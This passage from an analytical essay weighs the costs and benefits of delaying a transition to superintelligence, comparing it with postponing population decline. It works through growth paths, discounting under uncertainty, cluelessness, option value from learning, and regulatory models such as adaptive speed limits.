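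Research suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. When Jones includes this, the ceiling on income is only 1.6 to 1.9 times its current level, and postponing the decline raises the lower figure to about 1.7. The benefit of postponement could be large or fairly small, but in both versions the last generations are richer than people today. That result could be too optimistic, because small societies can also lose knowledge. Jones mentions that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years and that the people of nearby Flinders Island died out.

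Jones then lets people choose how many children to have. Parents in the model value children for their own sake but ignore how those children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have too few. With the parameter values he chose, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, while the best long-run outcome would be growth of 1.16 percent a year.

If society waits too long to end population decline, ending it stops being worthwhile. Once knowledge per person is very high, another child's ideas add little, and even the best policy then leads to an empty planet. In the model, this happens when productivity growth falls to about 0.1 percent a year, which takes about 260 years if growth starts at 2 percent. Holding the population constant for the first 30 years delays that point by only about four years, because knowledge per person keeps rising meanwhile. Temporarily postponing the decline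 is therefore a poor substitute for ending it.

A late recovery remains possible in Jones's model, even though he uses the word "trapped". His planner stops preferring one, partly because it maximises the wellbeing of a single founding generation and discounts the future by 1.1 percent a year. Someone who counts all future lives equally might still want the population to recover.

The argument also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on population. Geruso and Spears accept that technology might solve the problem, but warn that "depopulation could win the race." Technology seems to have the advantage, though, because at 1.66 children per woman, the population takes almost 90 years after the peak to halve, so the technology would have well over a century to arrive.

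### Whether a smaller world is in more danger

Geruso and Spears also worry that a smaller world would be easier to destroy. With fewer specialists, people might be unable to produce something as complex as a new vaccine. They would also find it harder to fund protection that costs the same however many people it protects, such as defense against an asteroid. If everyone is equally rich, a tax of 0.1 percent on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a tax of 50 percent on 10 million.

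The example is correct, but a population shrinking by 1 percent a year takes about 690 years to fall from 10 billion to 10 million. Asteroids are also a small part of the total risk. In a footnote, Geruso and Spears set aside threats that become more likely when there are more people, and these could well include the largest threats.

More researchers would bring both dangerous and protective technologies sooner, so whether having more of them is safer depends on the same questions as whether faster growth is safer. A larger population also includes more people who might misuse existing technology. Suppose that such misuse creates a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year when the population is 10 billion, and that the hazard is proportional to population. The chance of catastrophe over the whole decline would then be 9.5 percent. Keeping the population at its peak for thirty more years would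 raise that chance to about 12 percent, and if a vast future were at stake, the added risk would far outweigh the benefit of the extra lives. But if the hazard depends on technology alone, a shrinking world that stops progressing could remain at a dangerous level of technology for centuries.

Many people hope that a smaller population will relieve pressure on the environment. The Austin Chronicle reports David Attenborough's view that an early peak would make humanity's other tasks easier. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility changes the size of the population too slowly to help with climate change, since countries need to stop adding carbon to the air within a few decades. A larger economy could also better afford to remove the carbon already there. This reply works for carbon but doesn't address farmland, water or wildlife. An extra 0.3 trillion person-years would continue to place demands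 on all three because people would still need to eat.

### Whether the decline would reverse itself

None of the 27 countries with good records where women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children has yet returned to an average above 2. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility will remain below replacement until 2300. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that Geruso and Spears dismiss the possibility that later generations will want more children.

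Karpf has a point about the long run. The 27 countries went through many of the same social changes at about the same time, so they are not independent tests, and their records cover only a few generations. These records are good evidence that fertility will not recover on its own soon, but much weaker evidence about the year 2300.

Groups that have many children could also become a larger share of the population. Geruso and Spears answer that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many children raised in them leave. They cite a simulation in which the growth of such groups takes about seven centuries to have a major effect. How many people would be left by then depends heavily on how low fertility goes. Six hundred years after a peak of 10 billion, about 90 million would remain at 1.66 children per woman, but only about 140,000 at 1.2. The difference between such rates matters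 a great deal for the chance of a recovery, though Geruso and Spears say it doesn't matter for their conclusions, since either rate leaves only 20 or 30 billion births.

### Whether lost numbers are ever made up

Even if the decline stops, the population might settle at a lower level than it would have reached otherwise. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) find that standard population models often imply this outcome after sudden disasters that fall short of extinction. People who prioritize preventing extinction usually assume that humanity would recover from such disasters.

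They divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a disaster by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction the ratio is 1, because both are 100 percent. If half of humanity died and the population soon recovered, the ratio would be close to zero. They assume that governments already spend on each danger until another dollar would do present people the same amount of good whichever danger it was spent on. The ratio then shows how much good extra spending on a danger does in the view of someone who cares about every generation.

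| Model | What determines family size | After half the population dies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | The number of children people think ideal | Population stays 50% lower | 1 |
| Malthusian | Income, limited by natural resources | Population recovers | Near 0 |
| Barro-Becker | Income, and the wages parents give up | Population falls further | Above 1 |

When a disaster kills people but spares machines and buildings, workers become scarce and wages rise. Parents can then afford more children, but they also lose more pay by taking time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro-Becker model, the second effect is stronger when a disaster kills more than about 13 percent of people, so parents have fewer children. If the disaster destroys machines and buildings in the same proportion as people, wages don't change, so family size doesn't either, and the population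 stays permanently smaller.

The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,000, and that giving the survivor an average share of the world's capital would cost another $40,000. Doing both would make the population permanently larger by one part in 8 billion. Given an estimate of 10^24 future lives, every $100 spent would add about 275 billion lives, roughly 1,000 times a published estimate for preventing engineered pandemics. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally.

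A postponed decline can have the same kind of permanent effect. With a decline of 1 percent a year, a 30-year postponement makes the population 35 percent larger at every later date. If changing family norms stop the decline 200 years after the original peak, the population would settle at 1.83 billion instead of 1.35 billion. Over a million years, the difference adds up to about 470 trillion person-years, over 1,500 times the 0.3 trillion from the extra 30 years themselves. If natural resources determine where the decline stops, the final population is the same with or without the postponement.

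Resources seem more likely to limit an enormous future. The estimate of 10^24 lives is about 20 million times the number in MacAskill's illustration, so most of those people would have to live beyond Earth, and Alexandrie and Eden themselves treat the number of reachable galaxies as a Malthusian limit. If resources are the limit, multiplying a small change in today's population by 10^24 makes little sense. Their argument is stronger for a long future on Earth at a population size that people choose. It also assumes that governments spend well by the standards of present people, which is doubtful for spending on extinction risk.

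### Who benefits

All the estimates that add up person-years assume the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, the extra lives don't count, and most people alive today will die before the 2080s. Today's children might still benefit, because they will be old when the number of workers starts to shrink. But other people would have to bear and raise the additional children, and women would probably do most of that work.

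If average wellbeing is what matters, extra lives matter only through their effect on the average. Geruso and Spears argue that this effect would be good, because larger economies tend to be more productive per person. In Jones's equations, the 30-year postponement raises final income by 7 to 35 percent. Alexandrie and Eden, drawing on Tarsney and Thomas, add that if there is a very large population that no choice can affect, such as everyone who lived in the past, maximizing average wellbeing leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing total wellbeing.

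### A transition with no launch date

Population decline has several possible starting points, unlike a superintelligent system, which has a launch date. Yearly births seem to have peaked in 2014, fertility falls below replacement later, and the population peaks decades after that. Since the danger is mostly a state risk, Binder's rule for choosing a launch date doesn't apply.

People would also have time to reverse the decline. If a population of 10 billion shrank by 1 percent a year, about 6 billion people would remain after 50 years, and they could still decide to have larger families, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors. But recovery could become harder with time. Geruso and Spears cite the idea of a "low fertility trap", in which people get used to small families and organise their economies and lives around them.

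Nobody knows how to postpone the decline either. In 2019 Sweden and the United States both had 1.70 children per woman, although Sweden spends twice as large a share of its income on family benefits. Geruso and Spears also argue that coercive policies have done terrible harm without changing birth rates much, and they call for research into why fertility falls to come before any attempt to raise it. Postponing the decline would require more births, whereas a company can postpone a launch by not launching. In the example above, the population would fall to 7.4 billion after 30 years of decline, so holding it at 10 billion would take about 2.6 billion additional births.

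## When the growth path is unknown

The value of postponing a population decline depends mostly on how many people live afterwards, which nobody knows. The future after a successful launch of superintelligence is at least as uncertain. The economy might keep growing at a few percent a year, grow explosively, level off for a million years or collapse, and the loss from a year of delay is different in each case.

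### What a year of delay costs on each path

Let S be the chance of reaching the transition and surviving it, and W the value of the future after a success. Suppose a year's delay raises S by a fraction x and destroys a share s of W. The expected value changes from S × W to

S(1 + x) × W(1 − s)

For small changes, this is an improvement if x is greater than s. The break-even relative gain in the chance of success is therefore the share of later value that a year's delay destroys. (This leaves out the value of the waiting year itself, which favours delay slightly. The arithmetic here is the author's own.)

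If the end date moves with the delay, s is zero. If the end date is fixed, s is the value of the final year divided by the value of the whole future.

On a plateau that lasts N years, every year is worth the same, so s is 1/N.

If yearly value grows with the cube of time, it is kt³ after t years, where k is a constant. The total over T years is kT⁴/4, and the final year is worth kT³, so s is 4/T. A civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a constant speed might grow like this, because the volume it filled would grow with the cube of time. Ord points out that this assumes each new place provides a steady stream of value. If each place instead holds a fixed stock of resources that people use up when they arrive, value grows with the square of time and s is 3/T.

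If value grows by 2 percent a year, each year is worth 1/1.02 of the next. The total is therefore the final year's value multiplied by 1 + 1/1.02 + 1/1.02² and so on, which approaches 51. If the growth lasts at least a few centuries, the share s is about 1/51, or about 2 percent.

The table applies these results to the earlier example with a starting risk of 20 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

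| Path after a success | Share of later value lost per year of delay | Rise in an 80% chance of success that makes up for it | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any path with a moving end date | 0 | None | 30 years |
| Plateau, fixed end in 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.008 points | 29 years |
| Cubic growth, fixed end in 10,000 years | 0.04% | 0.03 points | 27 years |
| 2% exponential growth to a fixed end | 2% | 1.6 points | 1.4 years |

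Only the exponential growth path changes the conclusion much. On that path, a one-year delay makes every later year about 2 percent worse, which has the same effect as a 2 percent rate of pure time preference when the future is vastly better than the present.

A path that grows and then levels off behaves like a plateau, however fast it grew. If value rises for 500 years and then stays at its peak for a million, a year's delay loses about a millionth of the total. So the speed of growth matters much less than how long the peak lasts.

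The end date could also move by only part of the delay, as Ord mentions in his essay for Forethought. If a year's delay moved the end by six months, the future would lose half its final year, and the break-even gain would be half as large.

### Averaging over the paths

Someone who is unsure about the path might be tempted to average these percentages, using the probability of each path as its weight. That would be a mistake, because a given percentage of a huge future is worth more than the same percentage of a small one. The correct average is the expected loss divided by the expected value:

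break-even gain = sum of (credence × value lost) / sum of (credence × total value)

Credence means the probability that someone assigns to a path. Each path's percentage therefore counts in proportion to its credence multiplied by its value.

Suppose that annual value grows by 2 percent a year for 300 years, from 1 to about 380, and that we have a credence of one half that everything then ends. Otherwise, annual value stays at 380 for another million years. A year's delay loses 2 percent of the total value in the short future and about a millionth in the long one. The expected loss is about one part in 500,000 of the expected value, rather than the 1 percent we would get by averaging the two percentages, because nearly all of the expected value is in the long future.

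The same method handles doubt about whether the end date moves. Suppose a year is worth 1 now and 100 at the end, and ignore transition risk for a moment. A year's delay gains 1 if the end date moves, but loses 99 if it is fixed. If q is the credence in a moving end date, the expected gain is

1 − 100 × (1 − q)

Delay without any safety gain therefore improves the expected outcome only if q is above 99 percent, and hardly anyone could be that sure. But if 10,000 years worth 100 each lie ahead, the future is worth a million, and a loss of 99 is about 0.01 percent of it. A delay that reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would make up for that loss, even if the end date were certain to be fixed.

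The kind of ending is also related to how much the future is worth. Human-made endings, which are the most likely to move, could come fairly soon, while a civilisation that avoids them might last until the stars burn out. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a moving end after 1,000 years and a 10 percent chance of a fixed end after a billion. Delay without a safety gain then has an expected loss of 9, even though the end date probably moves. But at 100 a year, the billion-year future is so valuable that a relative gain of about one in a billion in the chance of success is enough to justify the delay.

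The end date may be fixed but unknown. Suppose outside dangers give the world the same chance of ending in each year it reaches, both before and after the transition. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a year's delay loses 1 in 10,000 of the expected value on both the plateau and the cubic path. Delay no longer loses four times as much on the cubic path, because most of that path's expected value comes from cases in which the world lasts much longer than average. This loss is part of the background hazard, so it should be counted only once.

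### What economic history suggests

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. The industrial period has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He attributed the difference to a slow changeover from farming.

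If the next jump is as large as the earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks. This precise forecast is based on only three past jumps, and the first is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy, which are hard to compare. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that history "weakly suggests" a new period of this kind within a century.

Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted in 1900. A simpler version of the model, which adds the growth periods together, would have predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version would have predicted only 22-fold growth. That version has also done poorly since 2000. It implied that the faster industrial growth would become dominant around 2020, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

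Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate periods with one rule:

growth rate = k × Y^B

where Y is world output and k is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people produce more ideas that everyone can use. Output then reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman adds random shocks to this rule and estimates from data since 10,000 BCE that B is 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The median date for infinite output is 2047.

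Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could either grow enormously or collapse. The oldest data are very uncertain, but changing them moves the median date only to between 2043 and 2050. The model does less well in other tests. It gives a median date of 2175 when fitted to population alone, and its typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE when fitted to income per person. Since 1960, actual growth has also fallen further and further behind the model's predictions.

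In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so the current one may too. Even so, 60 years of disappointing growth should reduce confidence in the model.

In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that one variable, some random noise and a few constants could describe such a varied economic history. He thinks each era may have been a mess with a rough upper limit on growth. A commenter who disagrees with much of his case still accepts that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up much before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, but says this would not rule out an explosion, because if each new period is a hundred times faster than the last, the periods also get shorter and shorter.

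These studies give some reason to take explosive growth seriously, but we can't tell from them how long a civilisation would last afterwards, which matters more to how much we would lose by delaying.

### Whether AI would bring explosive growth

The usual argument that AI could restart the acceleration is that machines would produce ideas, and the resulting wealth would pay for more machines. In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investment in computing power allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Growth in such a model can become many times faster than it is now. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He assumes that AI affects only about 5 percent of the economy's work. His estimate is therefore a reasonable warning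 against expecting too much from limited systems, but it has little bearing on a superintelligence that could do nearly all of that work.

The dispute also concerns what normal growth looks like. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1.5 points a year, it reaches 250 after a century. If it gains 1.5 percent a year, it reaches 443. Assuming additive growth also gives better long-term forecasts. This evidence makes continued 2 percent growth less likely, but it can't rule out a break with the past if machines take over research.

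People also disagree about when such a break might come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that people should plan for the whole range, and that treating the most likely date as certain would lose the chance to hedge. Plans should likewise cover the range of possible growth paths, taking into account both the likelihood of each path and the value at stake on it.

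Physical limits are the strongest reason not to expect exponential growth to last very long. At 2 percent a year, value would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in 10,000 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to provide about a million times as much value as the whole world does today. Explosive growth would reach the limits sooner. Hanson calculates that even if output doubled only once every two years, 20 doublings would take 40 years. He expects the economy to reach fundamental limits within a few decades after a new growth period begins.

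Roodman notes that the flow of usable energy from the sun and the planet's interior effectively caps output on Earth. He also simulates an economy that damages a slowly recovering stock of natural resources. Output begins to grow explosively, the resources run out, and output falls to zero. If the future ends this way, delaying development by a year also delays the end by a year, so no later value is lost. If the economy instead reaches its limits safely, the result may be a long plateau or cubic growth through space, where the loss from a year's delay is tiny.

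In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán similarly considers a path that grows almost exponentially at first and then approaches a cap, because only a limited amount of matter is within reach. If that cap lasts a long time, the path has almost the same break-even gain as a plateau.

Income can also grow faster than welfare. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 1, exponential growth in income per person raises welfare by the same amount each year, so s is about 2/T for a long future with a constant population. If γ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, and s approaches 1/N. Even measured GDP can grow steadily without an exponential increase in what people consume. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* explains this with a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year.

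The 2 percent break-even figure therefore seems reasonable only if the future ends within a few centuries, while growth is still exponential. Even a modest credence in a long future at the limits of growth should bring the figure close to zero.

### Discounting when growth is uncertain

Uncertain growth also affects the discount rate for money. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth means a higher rate. Suppose there is no pure time preference, γ is 2, and income per person will grow by either 0.5 or 2.5 percent a year forever, with equal probability. The discount rate is then either 1 or 5 percent.

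The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that we should average the present values rather than the discount rates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or 0.7 cents today. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent, lower than the 3 percent average of the two rates.

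| Years ahead | Single rate that gives the same average value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

The rate falls because the high-growth case hardly contributes to the average after a few decades. Almost all of the present value of distant-future benefits comes from the case in which people stay relatively poor.

In 2004, the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the opposite conclusion also looks sensible. If we average what a dollar invested today could be worth in a century, the 5 percent case accounts for most of the average. That average corresponds to a rate of 4.3 percent, which rises towards 5 percent over longer periods. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. A dollar does less good in a very rich world than in a poor one, and once the calculation includes this, both methods give a rate that falls towards the lowest possible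 one.

The uncertainty has to be lasting. If each year's growth were an independent draw, good and bad years would mostly cancel out over a century. Uncertainty would still lower the discount rate a little, since people save more when the future is risky, but the rate would be the same for every date.

Uncertainty about the discount rate can change whether delay is worthwhile. Suppose a successful transition yields a constant yearly sum of money, far larger than what people have now. At a rate of 3 percent, the best choice in the example with a 20 percent starting risk is to go immediately. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, the benefits are worth five times as much at 1 percent, so that case gets five times the weight. A year's delay then reduces the expected benefit by about 1.7 percent, and the best wait is about three years.

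None of this applies to a model that adds up years of life or welfare, but the mathematics is the same for an unknown hazard. Suppose the hazard after the transition is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. A civilisation lasts 100 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so its expected future is 5,050 years. Using the average hazard of about 0.5 percent would give only about 200 years.

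### When a remote possibility decides

Weighting paths by their value means that a very unlikely path can determine the answer. If each year is worth 100 for 10,000 years, with a fixed end date, the break-even gain is 0.01 percent. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that value grows from 100 by 2 percent a year for 1,000 years and then ends. That future would be worth about 2 trillion, so it adds about 2 million in expected value, compared with 1 million from the plateau. The break-even gain rises to about 1.3 percent.

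A second change adds a one-in-a-million chance of a civilisation that fills the supercluster for a billion years, with 10^13 times as much value each year as the world has today. This lowers the break-even gain to about one in a billion. Both changes in belief are far too small for evidence to confirm or rule out, yet the second makes the break-even gain over ten million times smaller.

In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman writes that his model makes the expected value of future output infinite, and that giving the model even a tiny weight beside an ordinary forecast has the same effect. If proceeding now and delaying both have infinite expected value, comparing those values can't show which is better.

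A constant yearly hazard keeps expected value finite on some growth paths, such as cubic growth, because the chance of survival eventually falls faster than value rises. With 2 percent exponential growth, the hazard would have to exceed about 2 percent a year to have this effect. A hazard that high is hard to believe for a civilisation that has survived its most dangerous period.

It seems better to exclude paths that break known physical limits, or to assume that their probability falls faster than their value rises. This judgment about the evidence removes long exponential growth but not the long plateau. Someone could also ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but the choice of cutoff would then largely determine the answer. People who reject both solutions may prefer to cap how valuable a future can be.

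But remote possibilities matter less for delay than this may suggest. Once long exponential growth is excluded, most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the break-even gain is zero, one in 10,000 or one in a billion. If waiting improves the chance of success by one percentage point, it is worthwhile in all three cases.

### When risk depends on the path

The averaging formula assumes that delay improves the chance of success by the same proportion on every path, but the features that determine growth may also determine risk. AI that speeds up all research could help people make it safe, but it could also be harder to control and more tempting for rivals to launch early.

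Suppose there are two equally likely futures, each lasting 10,000 years to a fixed end. A year is worth 100 in the rich future, and 1 in the modest one, the same as today. The chance of success is 80 percent in both. A year's delay has an expected loss of about 39, after counting the extra year of waiting. Let the delay raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points on average:

| Where the safety gain occurs | Value of the safety gain | Net gain from delay |
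|---|---|---|
| Equally in both futures | 505 | 466 |
| Only in the rich future | 1,000 | 961 |
| Only in the modest future | 10 | −29 |

The average safety gain is the same in every row, but delay is harmful in the last one. The value of a delay therefore depends partly on whether it would make the most valuable futures safer. If a pause worked well in a world of slow progress and weak competition but failed in a world of rapid progress, its average effect on risk would make it look better than it is.

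### When no credences seem justified

All these averages require credences, and it may be unreasonable to have precise credences about the next million years. Hilary Greaves discusses this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything we do could have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. In what she calls simple cases, we have no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so it seems fair to ignore them. In complex cases, there are serious arguments on each side but no clear way to weigh them against each other.

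Whether the end date moves looks like a complex case, because both kinds of ending are plausible. Giving each a 50 percent credence would hide how little we know.

One response is to use a range of credences and accept a conclusion only if it holds for every credence in the range. In the earlier example of a million-unit future, a year is worth 1 now and 100 at the end. If a reasonable credence in a moving end date could be anywhere from 10 to 99.9 percent, the expected effect of delay without a safety gain ranges from −89 to +0.9, so the rule doesn't settle whether to delay. But if the delay reduces risk by 0.01 percentage points, that adds 100, and delay is better across the whole range.

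People can therefore be clueless about the growth path and still have good reason to delay. Cluelessness about the risk itself is a harder problem. If a year's delay might lower the chance of success by half a percentage point or raise it by two, depending on which credences we use, its expected effect in the same example ranges from about −5,000 to +20,000, and knowing exactly how the economy would grow would hardly narrow that range.

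Other rules use no credences. Under maximin, people choose the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome of launching now is immediate extinction. If people are sure to survive a year's wait, the worst outcome of waiting is extinction a year later, so maximin favours waiting. The same reasoning applies every later year. If some other catastrophe could happen today, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin favours neither option. Neither result helps much in deciding when to make a transition.

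A milder version keeps the probabilities of catastrophe but applies maximin to the growth paths, so that only the least valuable path determines whether a delay is worthwhile. If that path is a plateau no better than the present with a fixed end, a year's delay is worthwhile even without safety progress, because it adds a certain year before the transition in exchange for a final year that people would reach only if they survived the transition. But the rule ignores the value that a delay would lose in a much better future, and the argument is mostly about that loss.

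Minimax regret selects the choice whose greatest possible loss, relative to the best choice on the same path, is smallest. In the example, without a safety gain, going now could lose at most 1, if the end date moves, while waiting could lose 99, if the end date is fixed. The rule therefore favours going now, although even a small safety gain can reverse this. The result also depends heavily on which paths people include. Adding a path whose final year is worth a million raises waiting's greatest possible loss to almost a million. Removing the credences makes the problem of remote possibilities worse, because a low probability no longer reduces a path's influence.

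## Delaying in order to learn

Most of the models so far fix the launch date or the growth path in advance. But people who wait may learn how dangerous the transition is and then decide differently. Unlike safety progress, learning does not itself reduce the danger, so it helps only if people can still act on what they find.

### Why an irreversible step can wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, but land left wild this year can still be developed next year. If people may learn more about the land's value in the meantime, a simple comparison of expected values understates the value of leaving it wild. The difference is the option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information. Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974.

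Suppose a new technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe and a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Compared with never using it, a safe technology is worth 100 and a dangerous one −100. A tenth of this value comes in the first period and the rest afterwards. Once the technology is in use, nobody can withdraw it. Using it now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40

This is better than never using it. Waiting one period gives up the first tenth, so if people learn nothing and then go ahead, their expected payoff is only 36. If they learn while waiting whether the technology is safe, they use it only if it is, and their expected payoff is 0.7 × 90, or 63.

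| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then use it | 36 |
| Use it now, permanently | 40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 63 |
| Use it now, withdraw it if it proves dangerous | 67 |

The option value is 27, the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it. Someone who ignored this value would compare 40 with 36 and go ahead too early. The result depends on irreversibility. If people could withdraw the technology after the first period, as in the last row, using it now would be the best plan.

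The test doesn't have to be perfect. If it never rejects a safe technology, waiting for it is worthwhile as long as it catches more than about 15 percent of dangerous ones. False alarms matter more than missed dangers in this example. If the test catches half of the dangerous technologies but also rejects a fifth of the safe ones, waiting is worth only 36.9, which is less than going ahead now.

### What bad news would save

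The option value is large here because people who get bad news can return to a tolerable life without the technology. That is less true in Bostrom's model of people already alive, where refusing the launch means death after about 40 years. Suppose a launch now has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise gives people 1,400 years. A perfect test would save each person 40 years in the 30 percent of cases where the launch would be fatal, or 12 years on average. But each year of waiting reduces life expectancy by about 24 years, because some people would die before a safe launch. The test is therefore worth a wait of only about six months.

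Similarly, on the impersonal view, if the future after a success would be vast, people who learn that the technology is dangerous and give it up forever still lose nearly all of that future. Learning of the danger is much more valuable if they can then make the technology safe or find another way to the same future. Bostrom's safety tests, which come between rounds of further safety work, can therefore justify longer waits than a single test that leads only to a launch or a permanent refusal.

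### When the delay is hard to reverse

The argument also assumes that people who wait can still go ahead later, but a pause can become permanent, as discussed in earlier sections. In the example with perfect information, waiting is still better than going now if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 37 percent. If the test catches only half of the dangerous technologies, with no false alarms, that limit falls to 19 percent.

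A rival could also make the decision first by using the technology in the second period without testing it. If the rival's version has the same 30 percent chance of being dangerous, waiting is still better unless the rival is more than 85 percent likely to do this. If the rival's version has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, the limit is again about 37 percent.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep regulatory options open. A government can do this without delaying development, by training inspectors and preparing legal powers so that it has the option to stop development later. Delay can even remove options, because a government that bans development without any procedure for lifting the ban may lose the option to restart it.

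People have decades to learn whether fertility is recovering on its own, so the argument from irreversibility gives little reason to act early on population decline unless low fertility becomes a trap.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also cause harm through misuse. In the model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

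*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A likely explanation is that more of the benefits and the damage then lie in the future, so it is worth giving up some early benefits to learn more first. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. According to the paper, a single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't produce the best outcome.

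The economist Joshua Gans (2025) considers the case in which regulators learn about AI's harms from its use. Slower adoption then slows learning, so the need for information is a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if adoption is reversible.

The disagreement is mostly about where information comes from. Fraud and faulty medical advice show up when people use a system, and companies can usually correct them. People would also learn from an irreversible loss of control, but too late to use what they learned. Experience with weaker systems helps only to the extent that stronger systems fail in similar ways.

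Small trials are the obvious compromise. In the two-period example, suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a trial at a tenth of full scale reveals the truth. If the trial itself is harmless apart from a small first-period loss, the plan is worth 63.4, slightly more than waiting for free information. Now let c be the chance that a dangerous technology causes its full, permanent damage even in the trial. The plan is then worth

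63.4 − 29.7c

If a trial is the only way to learn, it is better than full use now as long as c is below about 79 percent. If people could learn the same thing just by waiting, the trial is worthwhile only when c is below about 1.3 percent. So people who agree about the danger of a trial can still disagree about whether to run it because they disagree about what they would learn without it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

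*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society would like because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

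They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator sets for each period and changes as evidence arrives. The firm may choose any level below the cap. The right cap is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, does better for society than the cap in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours risk. A firm that likes risk too much may want to expand the technology even when that is bad for society. But if it chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably seen bad news, or wants to keep the technology small in case bad news arrives. Either way, its restraint is good for society too.

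When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one among the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The cap rises when the evidence improves, which partly addresses the worry about pauses that never end. But the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare. A real official who expects more blame for a disaster than for a lost benefit might keep the cap too low.

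The model has only one firm and assumes perfect enforcement. The guarantee also depends on how good the regulator's information is. A regulator who never learns would have no reason to adapt the limit, and in the two-period example would allow the technology immediately. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. The point about learning by doing is fair. The lack of harm is a weaker reason, because scaling may have been a bad gamble even though it turned out well.

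### When each generation decides for itself

*Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models a society in which nobody plans for the long run. Each generation lives for two periods. The young choose whether to use a risky technology, which gives them a benefit s. If the technology is dangerous, each use has probability λ of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe imposes a loss of 1 on everyone alive at the time, including the old, who get none of the benefit. If there is no catastrophe, the next generation becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

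Suppose that s is 0.2, λ is 0.5 and each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before. A generation that ignored the future would use the technology if it thought the chance of danger was below s/λ, or 40 percent. One use without a catastrophe lowers an estimate of 40 percent to 25 percent, and a second lowers it to 14 percent.

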